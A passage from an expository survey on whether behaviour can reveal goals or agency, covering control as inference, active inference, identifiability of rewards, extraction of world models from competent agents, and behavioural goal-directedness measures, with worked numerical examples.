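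Sampling from the original model and discarding most of the rude replies would give the same answers without any training. A fully tuned model is therefore both an optimal agent for the penalised reward and a perfect predictor of what the original model would write, given that the text passed the filter.

Outside randomness doesn't affect this result because the model writes every word itself. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on language models that act over many steps, proves the same result for whole trajectories, where the optimum is obtained by multiplying each trajectory's probability by the exponential of its reward. But if a trajectory includes random replies from a website or a person, training the model cannot change the odds of those replies, so in general no policy will produce that optimum exactly.

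Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that the Bayesian description is the better one. Without the penalty, the best policy is to repeat the single highest-scoring text forever, and models trained this way do lose fluency and variety. A method that minimises a different divergence from the target distribution, and is not equivalent to reward maximisation, gets comparable results. They infer that the training works because it matches a distribution, and that "reinforcement learning" only redescribes this. This is a good argument about which part of the objective keeps the texts varied, but it does not settle how the tuned network produces them, since any network with the right output probabilities meets the objective equally well.

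The theorem also describes an optimum that real training may never reach, so a partly trained model may be neither the ideal agent nor the ideal predictor. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent the target, and that their account does not yet explain how reward grows with KL divergence during training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that, in practice, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training at a chosen divergence.

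### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, puts prediction at the centre of action. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, compares it with the more familiar picture from economics. In both, the agent has a model of how the world works and how its actions change it. The economist's agent also has a utility function, and picks the policy with the highest expected utility. The active predictor has a goal distribution g instead, which gives a probability to each observation it might receive. It picks the policy that minimises

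expected surprise, E[−log g(x)], minus the expected information gain,

summed over time, where x is the observation and the information gain is how much x is expected to reveal about the hidden state of the world.

In Lionel Levine's words, "a goal is a prediction the agent works to make true." For example, an animal's goal distribution might give warmth a probability of 0.9 and cold 0.1, so that its surprise is 0.11 when it is warm and 2.30 when it is cold. If it would be warm with probability 0.3 in the open and 0.95 in a burrow, its expected surprise is 1.64 in the open and 0.22 in the burrow, so it goes into the burrow.

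To translate between the two pictures, let the utility of an observation x be log g(x). We can write any bounded utility function on observations this way, up to a constant. So apart from the information term, the active predictor is an ordinary utility maximiser in different notation.

But g differs from an ordinary forecast. The animal's model of the world gives warmth a probability of 0.3 in the open, and the animal needs that figure to see that it should move. It needs both distributions, but it revises its weather forecast when the forecast fails, and looks for shelter when warmth fails to arrive. According to Lionel Levine, an agent that used its own prediction in place of g would minimise surprise by going wherever things are most predictable, such as a dark, quiet room.

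Control as inference also needs something besides a forecast. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) compare it formally with active inference in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*. Control as inference leaves the world model accurate and adds optimality variables to it, while active inference biases the model towards observations the agent prefers. As a result, only active inference directly rewards the agent for gaining information, while control as inference makes it explore by acting at random. Millidge and colleagues also note that control as inference must assume that beliefs about future states follow the true dynamics, and that dropping this assumption typically brings back the risk-seeking.

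It is unclear how deep the difference goes, because it depends on how one formulates each theory. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives an equivalent of active inference from inference-based control with incomplete observations. Millidge and colleagues find a penalty for ambiguous observations in control as inference but not in active inference, while Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, report the reverse.

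Da Costa and colleagues also claim that any reinforcement-learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some prediction model and some preference model. If so, finding that a system fits the active-inference description does little to show whether it is "really" a predictor, because every reward maximiser that meets those assumptions fits it too.

### The value of finding out

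So far the agent has known the probabilities of the outcomes of its actions. Often it does not, and then an action may be good because of what the agent learns from it. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the posterior in control as inference ignores this, and they illustrate the failure with a very small problem. An agent repeatedly chooses among N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, so one try reveals which. The others give slightly less than 1.

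Over a long series of choices, the agent should try the second action once. It then loses at most 3, and 1.5 on average, compared with an agent that already knew that action's reward. The usual algorithm, soft Q-learning, uses average rewards, and the second action's average is 0. With 100 actions and unscaled rewards, soft Q-learning tries that action about once in 270 choices. Its expected loss grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

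K-learning, the fix that O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend, restores the average of exponentials, but only for what the agent does not know. If the agent is unsure whether an action gives a reward of +2 or −2, K-learning weights the action by the average of the two exponentials, which favours trying it. Random outcomes whose odds the agent knows, such as dice rolls, still count at their ordinary average. With 100 actions and all rewards multiplied by five, K-learning tries the unknown action 43% of the time, while soft Q-learning tries it about once in 15,000. The optimism that was harmful in the gamble is useful here because the agent learns the action's reward permanently after one try.

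*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) keeps the idea of inferring optimal actions but defines it properly, as finding the probability, given what the agent knows, that the best policy would visit a particular state and take a particular action there. Its example is a chain of states with a prize or a penalty of 1 at the far end, equally likely, and a tiny penalty for each step along it. Soft Q-learning leaves the chain with probability one half at every state, so with 20 states it needs about a million attempts to reach the end. Under the proper definition, setting out is optimal only if the prize is there, so an agent that has set out should keep going, and it reaches the end in two attempts on average. Computing this probability exactly is usually infeasible, so the paper also gives an approximation, VAPOR, which reaches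 the end on the first attempt. *EUBRL* (2025) instead adds an "uncertainty" variable beside the optimality variable, so that the agent gives less weight to its reward estimates while it still knows little.

O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that the popular methods work very well where exploration is not the bottleneck, but criticize them for approximating inference poorly. They maintain that learning to act is itself an inference problem, provided that the inference covers the agent's own future actions and what it will observe after them. So if a system goes out of its way to learn, that does not show it is doing something other than inference.

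### Who draws the line between choice and chance

Every version that works first specifies which variables the agent controls. Sergey Levine freezes the dynamics, Tolpin simulates them forward, and K-learning treats known odds differently from unknown facts. The conditioned process does not distinguish the variables the agent controls from the rest. In the two-action example, it is a list of three runs with their probabilities: 0.42 for the safe road, 0.57 for a gamble that pays off, and 0.01 for one that doesn't. The list doesn't show that the agent chooses the road but not how the coin lands.

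If the agent can load the coin, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence from a fair coin, the same posterior describes its best plan exactly, including making 98% of gambles pay off. After subtracting the penalty for steering, this plan is worth −0.82, compared with −1.38 for the best plan available to an agent that can't load the coin. Whether the posterior is a good plan or wishful thinking therefore depends on whether the agent controls the coin, which can't be determined from the posterior alone.

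The equivalence is therefore good evidence that a planner can be built out of inference, provided that what it controls is correctly separated from what it does not. It is much weaker evidence that a system that forecasts successful runs is already planning. Such a system may forecast a gambler's bet and the coin toss by the same calculation, and only the people who connect its forecasts to the world decide to place the bet as forecast and leave the coin to chance. Karwowski and Douglas note that experiments have found systems built this way relying on luck.

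## Theorems on what behaviour can reveal about goals

Recordings of successful runs cannot distinguish a filtered walk from a controlled one. The most that behaviour could ever provide is the exact probability of each response to every possible sequence of inputs, and even this does not determine whether a system has a goal, or which one. But if a tester also assumes that the system is competent, the tester can infer a lot from the same information about the system's goals or what it has learned about its environment.

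### Goals for everything

McGregor and colleagues represent a system as a transducer, a mathematical object that describes the system's input-output behaviour but not its internal workings. A transducer gives a probability for each possible next output. After it produces an output and receives an input, it becomes another transducer, which gives the probabilities for the next step.

To attribute a goal, they connect the system to a second transducer that serves as its environment. This environment takes the system's outputs and returns sensor readings. At each step it may also emit a success signal, which the system cannot see. The system is optimal for this environment if no other behaviour has a higher probability of producing success at least once. If it is optimal, an observer may describe it, without contradiction, as believing that it is in this environment and wanting success. The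 environment need not resemble the real one, because it represents what the system supposedly believes.

With this much freedom, every system can be interpreted as an optimal agent. For example, in an environment where success is impossible, every behaviour succeeds with probability zero and is therefore optimal. A walker that chooses each step by flipping a fair coin can thus be interpreted as an optimal agent that believes nothing it does will help.

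A stricter observer could require that the behaviour be the only optimal one for the goal. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that exactly the deterministic systems, those that never randomise, meet this requirement. For example, a metronome could be placed in an environment that awards a prize with probability 3/4 on every beat, as long as all earlier sounds have alternated between tick and tock. The metronome is certain to win a prize eventually. A rival that makes its first mistake on the third beat gets only three chances, and loses all of them with probability 1/64. The metronome's behaviour is therefore uniquely optimal, and an observer may say that it wants a prize and believes that strict alternation is the only way to keep getting chances to win one. The same construction works for any deterministic system.

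A system that randomises cannot meet the stricter requirement, because its chance of success is an average over the behaviours it mixes, and at least one of those does as well as the mixture. This excludes the loaded-coin walker, even though he is the unique optimum in the corridor under the KL penalty, which depends on the probabilities he uses, while a success signal depends only on what he does. The requirement therefore sorts systems by randomness rather than agency, accepting a metronome but rejecting an optimal controller.

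Even that line moves if the observer allows for limited memory. Suppose a driver must leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether he has already passed one. He has to use the same probability q of leaving at every exit, so he succeeds with probability q(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1/2, so tossing a fair coin at each exit is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory.

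McGregor and colleagues prove that even a contrived reading of a system continues to hold as the system keeps running. After any exchange of outputs and inputs, an optimal system is still optimal for an updated version of the same environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, because after success its actions no longer matter. Under any such reading, the system therefore appears to revise its beliefs rationally, although this can fail for systems with limited memory, such as the driver.

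These results lead them to doubt that anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by behaviour, even in principle. They don't hold that all readings are equally good, but they lack a standard that separates good readings from bad ones. Their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is far more productive for some systems than for others, and they suspect that a reading like the metronome's would rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent. That seems right, since the supposed belief contains the whole pattern of ticks, and an observer must already know the pattern to state the belief.

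### Why simplicity is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that simplicity, the obvious candidate for such a standard, fails. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly, and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce the policy.

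Any policy can be explained perfectly by several different combinations of goals and planning. Suppose a man walks to the same café every morning. The natural explanation is that he likes coffee and plans sensibly. He might also want nothing and have a planner that produces this walk whatever the reward. He might want to take exactly these steps for their own sake, or he might hate every step and have a planner that always picks what he hates most. All four explanations fit his behaviour equally well.

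Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself, because one short instruction ("apply this planner to this reward") converts the explanation into the policy. The odd explanations are close to this minimum because each consists of the policy plus a short instruction. They argue that a realistic account of the man's tastes and biases requires a longer program. Simplicity also can't settle whether he likes or dislikes something. Adding a minus sign to the reward function and another inside the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so an explanation on which he hates coffee is almost exactly as long as one on which he loves it.

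The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the natural explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim their result for "reasonable" languages, and what counts as reasonable is a long-standing open problem. But the minus-sign argument depends on very little about the language, and I see no natural way to avoid it using simplicity alone.

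 Their own remedy is to add normative assumptions, such as that people are roughly rational about certain things, which observation alone cannot supply.

The planner that ignores its reward function describes a system without a goal. So every agent's behaviour has a goal-free description about as short as any other, and every goal-free system has a goal-directed description. The goal is even harder to infer if the observer doesn't know the system's beliefs either. A sailor who heads north may want to reach the northern harbour, or may want to reach the southern one and wrongly believe it lies to the north. As Lionel Levine notes, the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a model of the world.

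### Finding the reward by changing the environment

A tester can infer more about a system's goals by assuming that the system acts optimally and knows how its environment works. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes two reasons why the reward may still be uncertain. The first is that some changes to the reward never affect the best behaviour. Doubling all the rewards or adding 5 to each leaves it the same in every environment, so no experiment can detect the change, but this is harmless because the order of preference also stays the same. The second is that the tester has tried too few environments. If a lamp hangs above the door in the corridor, a walker who wants the door and a walker who wants the lamp behave alike until someone moves the lamp.

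Amin and Singh show that a tester who can choose any transition probabilities can remove the second kind of uncertainty by binary search. For example, suppose a traveller's worst destination has value 0, the best has value 1, and an inn has an unknown value between them. The tester builds a fork where the left road leads to the inn and the right road leads to the best destination with probability q and otherwise to the worst. An optimal traveller goes right whenever q is greater than the inn's value. The tester can start with q = 1/2 and halve the remaining range each time, which locates the value to within a thousandth in ten forks.

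If the tester can use only a restricted set of environments, the most they can do is try them all, and every reward function that fits all the responses remains possible. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks to identify rewards, and notes that most earlier work used data from one fixed environment.

### Predicting an agent in new conditions

Even when the observer knows the goal, behaviour in one environment may not determine behaviour in another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this under assumptions that favour the observer. The system picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its internal model of causes and effects. The observer knows the utility and the results of every decision in the original environment. The system is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about those results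 are correct.

One example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two in five patients have healthy blood pressure. All of these do well on B, and half do well on A. Among the other patients, one in three does well on each treatment. A hospital then gives everyone a second drug that makes their blood pressure healthy. Nothing changes for the first group, but the earlier results don't show how the others will respond. Over all patients, B could help anywhere from 40% to 100%, and A anywhere from 20% to 80%. One AI might believe that B helps 80% and A helps 20%, while another believes that B helps 40% and A helps 80%. Both beliefs fit all the earlier results, but the first AI will choose B and the second will choose A.

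In this simple case, an observer can rule out a decision only if its best possible result is worse than another decision's worst possible result. Suppose nine in ten patients already had healthy blood pressure and responded to treatment as before. B would then help at least 90% of patients and A at most 55%, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose B. Predictions are most certain for conditions that often arose on their own in the original environment.

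This complicates any test that relies on an intervention. If a system does something unexpected after the intervention, it may lack the goal, or it may have the goal and a causal belief that its earlier environment never tested. Bellot and colleagues' observer assumes that the system is an agent but still cannot predict what it will do. The observer can run the new condition to find out, but this shows how the system behaves only in the conditions someone has tried.

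### Reading a world model from a policy

If a system succeeds in many different conditions, its policy contains a lot of information about the world. Lionel Levine's example is a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. A system that kept succeeding after rewirings like this would have to keep track of what each mechanism does.

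Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs close to optimally under a large set of changes to that environment. For an optimal agent, the model is exact. The theorem assumes that the tester knows the agent's utility, that the agent learns which change is in force, and that the agent's decisions do not affect the variables the model describes.

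The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose treatment A cures 90% of patients when a hidden variable is 1 and 20% when it is 0, while treatment B cures 50% in both cases. The tester sets the variable to 1 with probability α and gradually raises α. An optimal agent switches from B to A when A's cure rate, 0.2 + 0.7α, reaches 0.5, at α of about 0.43. This switching point gives the tester one equation about the treatments' effects, and other mixtures of interventions give more, until the tester can solve for the whole model.

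*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal instead of the environment. The agent receives a goal made of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of up to n sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. A tester can use the agent's policy alone to work out the probability of every transition in the environment.

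Suppose the tester wants to know how often a sticky latch opens when pressed, and the true probability p is 0.3.

1. The tester gives the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can step left, then press the latch ten times and have it open at most k times. Or it can step right, then press the latch ten times and have it open more than k times. It may wander as much as it likes between presses.
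2. Once the agent has taken its first step, it cannot influence how often the latch opens. The first step is therefore a bet on the latch.
3. The tester notes the first step for k = 0, then for k = 1, and so on.
4. The agent should step right for as long as "more than k" is the likelier result. The latch opens more than twice with probability 0.62 and more than three times with probability 0.35, so an optimal agent first steps left at k = 3. The tester's estimate of p is 3/10.

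With ten presses, an optimal agent switches at k = 3 for any p between about 0.26 and 0.36. More presses narrow this range roughly in proportion to their number. An imperfect agent is less informative, because it may take the worse bet when the two are close. If it is sure to achieve only half the best possible chance of success (δ = 1/2), it could switch at 2, 3 or 4. The region of close bets grows with the square root of the number of presses, so as a fraction of the presses it shrinks. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

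√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

which falls as 1/√n. Ten presses make a goal of 21 sub-goals, and for the latch with δ = 1/2 the bound is 0.20. With 2,001 sub-goals it is 0.02. Even an agent that usually fails reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal only for immediate results places no limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work.

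The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, with fixed probabilities, and that the agent observes it fully and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes uniform competence across goals, but real agents are good at some goals and very bad at others. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as 1/√n. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) handles uneven competence by certifying one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition.

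The extracted model describes the real environment, so these theorems avoid the triviality of the metronome's supposed beliefs, which were about an imaginary environment built to fit its behaviour. No such model could be extracted from a metronome, because it would fail almost every goal that the tester set. Competence at many goals is therefore a real difference in behaviour between systems that a tester can measure.

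### Why a predictor can pass

That difference does not separate agents from acting predictors. Suppose a predictor has learned from people who wander around the garden at random, sometimes pressing the latch. Someone gives it the latch goal, asks how successful runs begin, and carries out its forecast. A random wanderer always gets back to the latch eventually, so the chance of success after a step left is the chance that the latch opens at most k times in ten presses. For k = 3, 65% of successful runs therefore begin with a step left. If the predictor always takes the likeliest first step, it switches exactly where an optimal agent does, so the tester extracts the same latch probability p from both. If it samples its steps, the proportion of steps to the left reveals p even sooner.

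The extraction theorems therefore show that sufficiently capable agents contain predictors, but not that predictors are agents. A list of transition probabilities is a complete world model in this sense, but it can't choose actions until someone supplies a goal and a rule for choosing them. Richens and colleagues observe that an accurate model is enough, in principle, to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective, so turning a predictor into an agent may require adding little. They also caution that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

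If two systems respond identically to every possible input, they are the same transducer, and no behavioural test can separate them. Recordings from one environment are much weaker evidence that two systems are the same. For example, if a deterministic system receives one of two inputs and gives one of two outputs at each of ten steps, its policy has to specify a response to each of 1,023 possible input histories, including the empty one at the start. A single run shows ten of those responses, so two systems that agree on that run could differ in the other 1,013.

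This leaves a lot of room for experiments. If a new canal halves the distance to the harbour, an autopilot that knows about it and wants to arrive soon will take it, while a tracker built from old traffic will still forecast the detour past the lighthouse. An observer could reply that the tracker wants to see the lighthouse, but the tester can move the lighthouse, and if the tracker keeps to its old route, that rules out that goal too. Eventually the only goal left may be to follow the route it follows, which explains as little as the metronome's desire for a prize. But if one short description of a goal keeps predicting how a system responds to new obstacles and routes, the tester has learned something that the earlier recordings did not contain. The tester still has to assume that an agent would be reasonably competent at getting what it wants, since without some such assumption Armstrong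 and Mindermann's result allows any goal.

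## Behavioural measures of goal-directedness

Almost any behaviour fits some goal, so a behavioural test works only if the tester first assumes a model of how agents behave. Several research groups have stated such a model explicitly and turned it into a formula or an experiment. None of them designed their measures to detect goal-conditioned predictors, but the measures are precise enough to work out what result each would give for one.

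### Two explanations of one recording

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a recorded trajectory. One treats the system as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and the other as an agent, which picks outputs that serve a goal. Each explanation gives the recording a probability, averaged over many specific devices or many specific agents. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule then gives

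P(agent | recording) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where the two M's are those averages.

The experiment used a grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A device responds only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. These give 24 possible situations, and in each one the device has a fixed probability of making each move. An agent wants one of the balloons and takes a best move except for an unknown share of errors. The table gives −ln M for each trajectory, where a smaller value means a better explanation.

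| Trajectory | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Going round in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The straight run favours "agent" by about 940 to 1. For the change of balloon, the agent explanation has to allow for switching goals; otherwise its figure is 92.1 and the device explanation does better.

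For the filmed walkers, suppose the goal is to stand at the door after four steps. An error-free agent of this type chooses evenly among moves that still allow it to arrive. It gives the four surviving runs probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which comes to an average of 2.25 bits per clip, compared with 4 bits for a fair-coin device. But a device with a separate bias for each position and time can learn those biases from the film, and then it needs only 2 bits per clip. With enough clips, it needs fewer bits in total than the agent. If the tester instead models the agent as a KL controller, the agent also needs 2 bits per clip and has no biases to learn, so it needs fewer bits in total than the device. The verdict on the same film therefore depends on which models the tester chooses.

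A wider choice of devices does not fix this. Orseau and colleagues also describe an ideal version that includes every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. Because some of those programs are planners, describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of a program that interprets agents to the description. The evidence for "agent" therefore has a fixed limit, however long the recording. They suggest penalising slow programs to weaken this effect.

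### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the contest with a score. The tester proposes a utility function U and asks how much better it predicts the system's choices than guessing does. Since an agent may want something and be bad at getting it, they consider every attainable level of average utility, and for each level take the policy that reaches it while otherwise being as random as possible. In a Markov environment these are the soft-optimal policies familiar from control as inference, which choose action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)). Here β measures competence. It is zero for random behaviour, large for near-perfect pursuit of U and negative for avoidance. The maximum-entropy score of a policy π is

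MEG = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k))],

where the sum runs over decisions and k is the number of options at each.

Suppose a mouse has to go left or right and heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy assigns the same probability, and the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores log 2, or about 0.69, which is the maximum for a single two-way choice.

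They also scored policies in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent towards it. An optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it was three squares long, since reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. When they used a small neural network to search for the best-fitting utility instead of fixing it in advance, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares and the search could find a narrower goal that covered only those.

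It is possible to work out whether this score could ever separate an agent from a goal-conditioned predictor. For a soft-optimal policy, log π_β(a|s) equals β[Q(s,a) − V(s)], where V is the soft value of the state. Q is the utility earned now plus the average V of the next state. When we add these terms along a run and average, every V except the first cancels, and for n decisions

MEG = max over β of β(E_π[U] − V_β(start)) + n log k.

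The tested policy affects the score only through its average utility, E_π[U], so two systems with the same average utility get the same score even if they differ in other ways.

In the corridor, anything that always reaches the door scores log 4, or 2 bits, for that goal. This includes the film, the clerk with his table, the planner, and a walker who mechanically goes right, right, right, left. More generally, in deterministic settings, a predictor that conditions on exp(βU) with a uniform prior policy is one of the soft-optimal policies in the formula. The formula uses those policies as its model of an agent, so the score cannot be evidence that the predictor is not an agent.

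Random environments leave a little room for telling a predictor from a planner. In the earlier choice between a safe reward and a gamble, a predictor that simply conditions on success does slightly worse than chance and scores 0.01, while a planner that holds the dynamics fixed scores 0.11. When all rewards are multiplied by four, the predictor nearly always gambles and scores 0.54, close to the planner's 0.60, because MEG counts doing worse than chance as equally systematic. MacDermott and colleagues mention a signed version that would separate the two by making the predictor's score negative, but it works only if the tester knows the utility. A tester who is free to choose the utility can assume that the system values the jackpot highly, which makes the predictor's gambling look competent.

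They present the score as a measure of the evidence that some chosen variables provide, and warn that the choice of variables matters a great deal. With a flexible enough class of utilities, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would reveal very little. The score also covers only the situations the system actually meets, and they suggest looking at behaviour under interventions as a remedy.

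### Whether the system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define a system as an agent if it would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe does not meet this definition, because it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. They object that the device-or-agent comparison considers only what a system actually does, and so may count the rock as an agent.

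Their test needs experiments. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right, moves the way it chose with probability 0.75, and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The tester changes one such mechanism at a time, makes sure the mouse can find out about the change, and checks whether its decision rule changes. Two further checks identify what the mouse is after:

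- If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it should stop responding to where the cheese is.
- If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop responding to how slippery the ice is. It cared about position only as a means.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct map of decisions and goals if, among other assumptions, every agent responds optimally to every change. They apply it to worked examples, not to real systems.

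A goal-conditioned predictor can pass this test. Consider one trained on data from mice that choose at random, and used to forecast the choice of a mouse that gets the cheese. When the cheese is probably on the right, it gives "right" a probability of 0.70. If it is told that the cheese is now on the left with probability 0.9, that probability drops to 0.30. If it is told instead that the choice has no effect on the mouse's position, the probability is 0.50 wherever the cheese is. Conditioning on success makes the forecast depend on the cheese's location only when the choice affects whether the mouse gets it, which is the test's criterion for an agent. The theorem does not cover this predictor, because it does not choose optimally, but a tester who followed the procedure would still draw the mouse's decision in the same place as for an agent.

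This result assumes that the predictor receives the new facts. Two laboratory tests from animal psychology show what happens when it does not. In outcome devaluation, Dickinson's test with the lever-pressing rat, the experimenter makes the food unappealing, for instance by pairing it with illness, and then offers the lever without delivering food, so that the rat cannot learn anything new from pressing. If the rat keeps pressing, the pressing counts as a habit. In contingency degradation, the food stays attractive, but the experimenter also delivers it when the rat has not pressed, until pressing no longer makes food any more likely. A goal-directed rat should then press less, even though food still often follows pressing.

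Suppose a predictor is trained on data from rats that press in half of all minutes, and food arrives in half of the minutes with a press and in none of the others. Every minute with food then contains a press, so the predictor, conditioned on food, forecasts a press with certainty. After degradation, food arrives in half of the minutes whether or not there is a press. A predictor that receives the new frequencies lowers its forecast to one half, the rate of the prior policy, and passes the test, but one with the old frequencies in its weights keeps forecasting a press with certainty. An agent that finds pressing tiring would stop altogether, while an agent with a KL penalty for departing from the prior policy would also return to one half.

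Devaluation changes the goal. If the predictor takes the goal as an input, the tester can replace "gets food" with "gets water" and the forecast will change to match. If training has fixed the goal in the weights, spoiling the food does not change the forecast. A predictor of animals and people in general can pass the test because the animals it predicts would pass. If its data include rats that fell ill and then avoided the lever, it will forecast that a rat with this history avoids the lever too.

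Wiring the thermostat to an air conditioner, as in Levine's example, is a harsher form of degradation because the action then has the opposite effect. Suppose a predictor replaces the thermostat. In the old records, the output was on half the time, and the room was warm an hour later in 90% of cases with the output on and 20% with it off. Given that the room will be warm, the output is on with probability 0.82. If the rewiring changes the figures to 5% and 20%, that probability falls to 0.20, so a predictor with the new figures mostly leaves the output off. A predictor still using the old figures chills the room, as the thermostat does.

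The results depend on what the system receives at the time it acts:

| Received when acting | Goal changes | Effects of actions change |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the goal nor the effects | No response | No response |
| The goal only | Adapts | No response |
| The effects only | No response | Adapts |
| Both | Adapts | Adapts |

The rows apply to planners as well as predictors. A planner with a frozen model of the heater fails the thermostat test, even though it works out the expected consequences of every action. A language model can receive both the goal and a description of the world as text, so whether it predicts or plans, it could in principle respond to both changes without any change to its weights.

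Kenton and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether the process that designs or trains it is included. A thermostat is not an agent on their definition, but a thermostat together with its designers is, because they would have built it differently if it controlled a cooler. Similarly, a policy learned by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has ended, but the training process is. The frozen policy network of the Go program AlphaGo would therefore not count as an agent, although Orseau and colleagues give it as an example of something that strongly invites a description in terms of goals.

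If the tester allows retraining, nearly every predictor passes. One that learns from new recordings of random behaviour picks up the new effects and conditions on them. Even a pure imitator, with no goal to condition on, will adapt if the people it imitates have adapted. The result is then correct for the whole loop of people, recordings and training, but the adaptation should not be credited to the predictor alone. To test the predictor itself, the tester has to freeze it, and to freeze the agent as well for a fair comparison.

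### Change as a requirement

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, make something like retraining part of the definition. They sort systems by how they turn an input I into an output R, leaving aside random noise:

- Class I: R = αI. The system scales the input by a factor that does not depend on it, and has no memory.
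- Class II: R = T[I]. The transformation T can reshape the input and draw on a memory of past inputs, but T itself never changes.
- Class III: R = Tₜ[I], with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R). Each output changes the transformation that the next input will meet.

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough. In simulations, they drove three systems with a regular wave and plotted output against input. A thermostatic switch produced fixed lines. A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past current, repeatedly traced the same loop, which indicates memory. A modified memristor that adjusted its own sensitivity traced a loop that drifted.

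A predictor with fixed weights that remembers the path so far seems to belong in Class II, and one that keeps learning belongs in Class III. But a planner with a fixed model of the world would also be in Class II, so the criterion would not count it as an agent, however well it planned. The criterion tests whether a system learns, and both agents and predictors can exist with or without learning.

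The classes are also less distinct than their formulas make them look. If G never changes, one can describe a Class III system as a Class II system with more memory by counting Tₜ as part of that memory. Kagan and colleagues put recurrent neural networks in Class III, although a trained network usually carries information forward with fixed weights, much as the ordinary memristor does under a fixed law. They object to accounts on which agency depends on the observer's frame of reference, because agency could then not be an objective feature of a system. Their own classes seem to depend on a similar choice about what counts as memory and what counts as the rule.

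### Having an ability and using it

All the measures so far risk confusing weak pursuit of a goal with lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of capabilities − random result).

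A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly. Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. Random pairs average 16 cm. If the model measures well enough to average 17.6 cm but actually averages 17.2 cm, it gains 1.2 cm over random out of a possible 1.6 cm, so it scores 0.75.

The researchers test each ability separately to estimate how well a model would do if it used its abilities fully. In one test, the model only has to estimate a block's height, using as many measurements as it likes, each with a random error of about 10%. The researchers then simulate 10,000 towers built by a builder whose estimates are as inaccurate as the model's but who always acts on them. There are four main tasks: (1) building the tallest possible two-block tower; (2) dividing blocks into two towers of nearly equal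 height; (3) building such equal towers while 20% of actions fail at random and Wikipedia excerpts interrupt the work; and (4) a combination of all of these. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

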